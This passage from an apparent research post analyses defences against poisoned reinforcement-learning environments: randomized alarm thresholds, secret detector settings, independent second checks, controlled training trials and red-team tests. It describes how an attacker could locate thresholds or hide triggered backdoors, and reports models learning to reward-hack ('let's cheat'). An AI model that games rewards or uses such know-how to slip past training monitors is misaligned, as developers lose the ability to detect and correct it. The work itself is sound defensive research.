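The reduction is only 7% in the last row, where the false alarm rate is the same as the simple detector's with a threshold of 3. The real benefit could be even smaller, because a supplier that can't predict its own pass rate to within several points already faces something like a random threshold.

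Umsonst and colleagues admit that their assumption about alarms mostly favours the defender. An alarm about a training environment only starts an investigation, and the investigator may mistake the poison for an ordinary defect. They also show that the defender should always use the highest threshold, rather than randomize, if attacks are so rare or harmless that the expected damage is less than the saving from fewer false alarms. In their simulation of a plant with four water tanks, the defender used the highest of six thresholds half the time in two of the three scenarios.

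Anand, Hassan and Sandberg (2025), in *Feasibility of Randomized Detector Tuning for Attack Impact Mitigation*, derive conditions under which switching thresholds reduces the impact of stealthy attacks. They plot the attacker's impact against the average time between false alarms. If the curve is concave (it flattens as it rises), switching between two thresholds gives a lower average impact than a fixed threshold with the same average time between false alarms.

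For a stateless detector that adds up the squared errors of m sensors, they proved that the curve is concave if the threshold is at most m − 2. This result has little practical use, because a system not under attack would exceed such a threshold more than half the time. For even numbers of sensors, they found an exact condition for concavity, which held in all the cases they plotted. In an example with one sensor and very frequent false alarms, switching did worse than a fixed threshold. For a cumulative sum with a fixed allowance, they proved that switching helps if the impact rises linearly with the alarm limit, but they confirmed this linear rise only in a numerical example.

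These results don't carry over directly to reward monitoring, because Anand and colleagues average the time between false alarms instead of the false alarm rate. Thresholds of 2 and 4 give average times of about 22 and 15,800 checks, which average about 7,900. But a developer who used each threshold half the time would get a false alarm every 44 checks on average. Their attacker also knows which threshold is in use, and so would gain 3 on average in the example, compared with 2.28 under a fixed threshold with the same false alarm rate. So at equal false alarm rates, randomizing helps in this example only if the attacker doesn't know which threshold is in use.

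The developer should draw one threshold for each environment and keep it for the whole run. If the threshold were redrawn at each of 20 checks, almost any environment above 2 would eventually meet the low threshold, because pass rates that are high at one check tend to stay high. The detector would then behave much like one with a fixed threshold of 2 and raise the same false alarms.

Randomizing the threshold works better against a supplier with many environments, if one alarm is enough to expose them all. Suppose the developer applies a threshold of 2 to a random 5% of environments and 4 to the rest, which gives the same false alarm rate as a fixed threshold of 3.04. A supplier whose 100 environments all score just below 4 has a 0.6% chance of avoiding an alarm (0.95¹⁰⁰). The supplier does better to keep every score below 2, about a third lower than the fixed threshold would allow. This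 requires almost nothing from the developer beyond the investigations, but those have to be good enough to recognise the poison.

### Secret settings and secret methods

A supplier aiming for a normal reward curve has to know roughly what is normal and predict how the developer's model will behave. The developer can make this harder by withholding the model it is training, the pass rates of its comparison environments and the results of any alarms.

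Withholding the model makes the reward curve harder to predict, but the supplier can still test poisons on openly available models. *Backdoors in RLVR* used such models as stand-ins and kept only the tasks that worked on them. Without this filtering, the harm rate fell from 65% to 23%, about what the trigger achieved on a model without poisoned training.

Alarm results may be the most important thing to keep secret, because a supplier could use them to find the threshold. Suppose the supplier knows only that alarms start at a pass rate between 40% and 72%. If it could control its pass rates exactly, five harmless deliveries would locate the threshold to within one percentage point, since each result halves the range. Noise would slow this search, and so would a developer who responds late or mixes alarms with ordinary complaints about quality.

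Secrecy also hurts the developer, because environment suppliers who get no feedback will deliver more tasks that are too easy or too hard. A reasonable compromise is to tell suppliers which problem a batch has, without sending them reward curves.

These designs don't violate Kerckhoffs's principle if their secrets are settings that the developer can change, like a cryptographic key, rather than the method itself. For instance, Umsonst and colleagues' defender hides only the current draw. The table applies this distinction to rewards.

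| Secret | How a supplier could learn it | What it takes to replace it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The threshold for an environment | Reading the detector's settings | A new random draw |
| Which attempts the developer scores again | Reading the detector's settings | A new random draw |
| Pass rates of comparison environments | Detailed feedback | New environments or a new model |
| The code of a second check | A leak by staff | Writing and testing a new check |
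| That the developer monitors pass rates | Talking to other customers | Nothing can replace it |

The further down the table a secret is, the less a developer should depend on it.

Gao and colleagues discuss similar choices in their proposal to hide a program's memory layout from intruders. Shifting a whole section of the program by one random distance is easy, but then everything depends on a single secret. Reordering the functions inside the section takes more work but gives each one its own random offset. The researchers warn that an intruder's code running inside the program could read the layout from memory. A supplier's verifier also runs on the developer's machines, so the detector's settings should be stored elsewhere, and the verifier should have no network connection through which to report what it finds.

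None of these measures stops an insider. *Insider Training* (Draganov, Bhongade et al., 2025) describes employees and misaligned models as the most capable attackers, because they have direct access to the training data and rewards. A supplier with a helper among the developer's staff might know even this week's draw.

### A second check on the same attempts

In a second check, the developer scores some of the same attempts with a method that the supplier neither wrote nor sees, and counts how often the two scores differ. Verifiers written in good faith also make mistakes, so the developer looks for suppliers whose environments produce more mismatches than usual.

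This would expose the poisoned verifier in the eight-attempt example, which pass rates could not. That verifier rewards two wrong attempts and rejects two correct ones, so an accurate second check disagrees with it on four of the eight. If honest verifiers disagree on 2% of attempts, four or more disagreements would happen by chance about once in 95,000 groups. The supplier's disguise doubles the number of disagreements, because keeping the pass rate steady requires rejecting one correct attempt for every wrong one rewarded.

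A fainter poison takes more data to detect. Let d be the disagreement rate of honest verifiers and s the amount that the poison adds. The number of attempts needed for an expected z-score of 3 is

n = 3² · d(1 − d) / s²

With d = 2% and s = 0.5 points, this is 9 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.005², or about 7,000 attempts. With that many attempts, the developer has only an even chance of an alarm at z = 3. An 84% chance requires about 12,500 attempts.

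| Honest disagreement rate | Added by the poison | Attempts needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 2 points | about 440 |
| 2% | 0.5 points | about 7,100 |
| 2% | 0.1 points | about 176,000 |
| 0.5% | 0.5 points | about 1,800 |
| 10% | 0.5 points | about 32,400 |

The 2% is an assumption. The out-of-date verifier mentioned earlier was wrong in about 10% of cases, so the last row may be more realistic for some environments.

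A larger sample doesn't help if honest environments differ too much. If their disagreement rates have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, an extra 0.5 points in one environment can't produce a z-score above 1. But a disagreement, unlike an unusual pass rate, points to a particular attempt that somebody can read. At a 2.5% disagreement rate, 7,000 attempts would produce about 175 disagreements, about 35 of them caused by the poison.

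Using a program to score 7,000 attempts a second time is cheap, while a person who took ten minutes over each would need nearly 1,200 hours. But writing an independent check for every environment is expensive, because it duplicates much of the work the developer paid the supplier for. It makes sense to write checks only for randomly chosen environments. These checks shouldn't use the supplier's reference answers, because a false answer could then mislead both the supplier's scoring and the check.

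A second check of the answers misses poisoning in which the rewarded answers are correct. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, the verifier had not been compromised, so an independent check would have agreed with it. That means s would be zero, and no sample would be large enough to detect the poisoning. The harm was in the rest of the attempt, which an answer check does not examine. Such a check would also miss the backdoor that Zhang studied, in which the model got correct answers from an outside tool.

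A developer can widen the second check to cover whether they would want to reward the attempt, not only whether the answer is right. This should catch more kinds of poison, but the results will differ from those of honest verifiers more often, so more attempts will be needed. It also requires human readers or AI auditors, and most of the alarms from Zhang's auditors were false.

### Training with and without a supplier

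In a controlled trial, the developer trains one copy of a model with a supplier's environments and another without them, then compares how the two behave on the developer's own tests. This can reveal a poison that affects neither the rewards nor the answers, because it measures what the model has learned. Some laboratories already run such comparisons to check whether a supplier's data is useful, so they would mainly need to add tests for unwanted behaviour.

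Yudelson and Ivanov made a similar comparison in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. They trained two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a varied set of coding environments that the models could cheat. Both learned to cheat reliably, even in new environments with a different structure. GPT-OSS 120b often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and both models sought reward more than their untrained versions did. So tests outside the training environments can detect a bad habit learned inside them. But a comparison with an untrained model shows only the combined effect of all the environments. To trace the habit to one supplier, the developer has to compare against a model trained without only that supplier's environments.

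That quickly becomes expensive. Mechanize estimates that computing costs $2,400 per task, so training on 10,000 tasks would cost $24 million. Suppose a trial run on a smaller model costs a tenth of that. With 20 suppliers, one complete run and 20 runs that each leave out one supplier would cost about $50 million. The estimate of each supplier's effect would still depend on a single pair of runs, and chance alone can decide whether a model learns to cheat.

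A cheaper design includes a random half of the suppliers in each run. After 24 runs, each supplier has been included in about 12, so the developer can compare the runs with and without that supplier. Because each run uses only half the tasks, the 24 runs cost about $29 million in total. That is still too much for routine use, and I expect developers to save such trials for suppliers they already suspect because of other checks.

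A trial on a smaller model may also underestimate the danger. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and found that the attack worked better on larger models. Poisoned environments may follow the same pattern.

Controlled trials can expose behaviour that is always present, so an attacker that expects them will make the behaviour depend on a trigger. Zhang's poisoned tool, for example, could give a model a lasting preference for certain brands, which the developer could find by asking both copies for product recommendations.

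Unknown triggers are the main weakness of these trials. The poisoned models in *Backdoors in RLVR* were almost as safe as the clean ones until the trigger appeared. If a model gave harmful answers to 15% of test requests normally and 65% with the trigger, a developer who knew the trigger would need only about 20 requests per model to detect the difference at z = 3. If the developer didn't know the trigger and one request in 1,000 contained it by accident, the overall harm rate would rise by only 0.05 percentage points, and the developer would need about nine million requests per model.

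The developer can improve these odds by attaching excerpts from the supplier's tasks to its own safety tests. If the model learned the trigger from the supplier's environment, the trigger must be somewhere in that environment. If 2% of the tasks contain it, the harm rate rises by one percentage point, and about 23,000 requests per model are enough to detect the increase. This could still fail if the trigger works only in a particular setting, or if it is a combination of features that the excerpts break up.

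A trial can also point to the wrong supplier if clean environments strengthen a backdoor planted earlier, as in Zhang's experiments. The developer can check for this by repeating the trial from a different starting model. If the behaviour appears from only one starting model, that model's earlier training is the more likely source, although an attacker could have split the poison between that training and the environments.

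### Training against the worst plausible reward

A developer can try to make training less sensitive to false rewards instead of trying to detect them. The easiest step is to limit the size of rewards. This stops attacks that need extreme values, but not later attacks that stay within the limits.

*Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) considers an attacker who wants the learner to adopt a target policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation. The attacker changes the rewards as little as possible while making the target policy better than every alternative by a chosen margin. As a result, some alternatives end up exactly that margin behind. The learner can use this pattern to work out what the true rewards might have been, and then choose the policy with the best worst-case result across those possibilities.

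Take a single choice between two actions, A and B. Their true rewards are 1.0 and 0.4, and the attacker wants the learner to choose B by a margin of 0.1. The smallest change that achieves this lowers A by 0.35 and raises B by 0.35, so the learner sees 0.65 and 0.75. If it knows the margin, it can infer that the true rewards are

A = 0.65 + a and B = 0.75 − a

for some unknown a of zero or more. Always choosing B could be arbitrarily bad, since a could be large. Choosing each action half the time gives 0.70 whatever a is, and no other strategy guarantees more. The learner's true reward is then 0.70, compared with 0.40 without the defence and 1.0 without an attack.

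Banihashem and colleagues proved that the defended policy's true score is never lower than its score under the poisoned rewards, so the learner can treat the score it sees as a minimum. In an example with four positions in a row, the true score was −0.42 without the defence and 0.03 with it, and the best possible was 0.34. They also proved limits on how much the attack can lower the learner's true score, but only under a condition on how actions affect later situations. When that condition fails, the learner can do worse with the defence than without it.

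The guarantee holds only if the attacker makes the smallest possible change and the learner doesn't underestimate the margin. If the learner underestimates the margin, the defence has no effect and the learner adopts the attacker's policy. If it overestimates the margin, it may defend against an attack that never happened. In the two-action example, honest rewards of 0.65 and 0.75 would lead it to settle for 0.70. A strategic attacker can choose a larger margin than the learner expects, but it must then change the rewards more, which may trigger other detectors. Random variation added after the attack also weakened the defence, because it obscured the exact gaps the learner looks for.

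The method also requires a small, finite set of situations and actions whose consequences the learner knows, which a language model working on code does not have. A rough equivalent would be to reward an attempt only if the supplier's verifier and a second check both accept it. In the eight-attempt example, only the two attempts that are correct and have the trait would then earn reward. Measured as before, the push towards the trait falls from 2 to about 1.2, and the push towards correctness rises from 0 to about 1.2. The trait still spreads, because the poisoned verifier can reject correct attempts that lack it. If a reliable second check were available for every attempt, the developer would do better to train on that check alone.

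### Testing a detector against people who know it

To test a detector fairly, the developer needs a red team that plays the malicious supplier and knows how the detector works. Draganov and colleagues describe their work as the first to study, under realistic constraints, how poisoning attackers and defenders interact in both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In their new reinforcement-learning attack, a grader gives a model poisoned rewards to misalign it, much as a malicious supplier's verifier would. They tested their attacks against defences that work on the training data. A test of reward monitoring could have the same structure, with the detector as the defence.

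The red team should get the list of monitored statistics, a sample of honest reward curves, the detector's code and the possible thresholds, but not the current random draws. It should be able to make several deliveries and get the same feedback as a real supplier, because otherwise the test would miss attacks that use the feedback to locate the threshold. The team's goal should be to change the trained model measurably, not just to produce odd reward curves. The change could be measured by, for example, the success rate of a harmless stand-in for a backdoor.

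Before the red team starts, the developer has to set the false alarm rate using honest environments that played no part in building the detector. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.27% of honest environments trigger an alarm, the developer would have to test about 1,100 of them and get no alarms. The collection should also include environments with ordinary leaks and broken tests, because a detector tuned only on clean ones will raise more false alarms in practice.

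An evaluation should report how much an attack can change the model without being detected, at the stated number of false alarms per run. A useful report might read: "At ten false alarms per run, the best undetected poison raised the harm rate from 15% to 40%, after six weeks' work by four people." The report should include the effort because the result is only a lower limit on what an attacker could do, and another team might find a worse attack. It is better to report results at several false alarm levels, since the detector that does best at ten false alarms per run may not do best at one.

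The test is also worth repeating with the secret settings revealed. With thresholds of 2 and 4, for example, the attacker's expected gain rises from 2 to 3 once it knows the draw, while the fixed threshold allows a gain of 2.28 whether or not the attacker knows it. A developer who doubts the draw will stay secret should therefore choose the fixed threshold.
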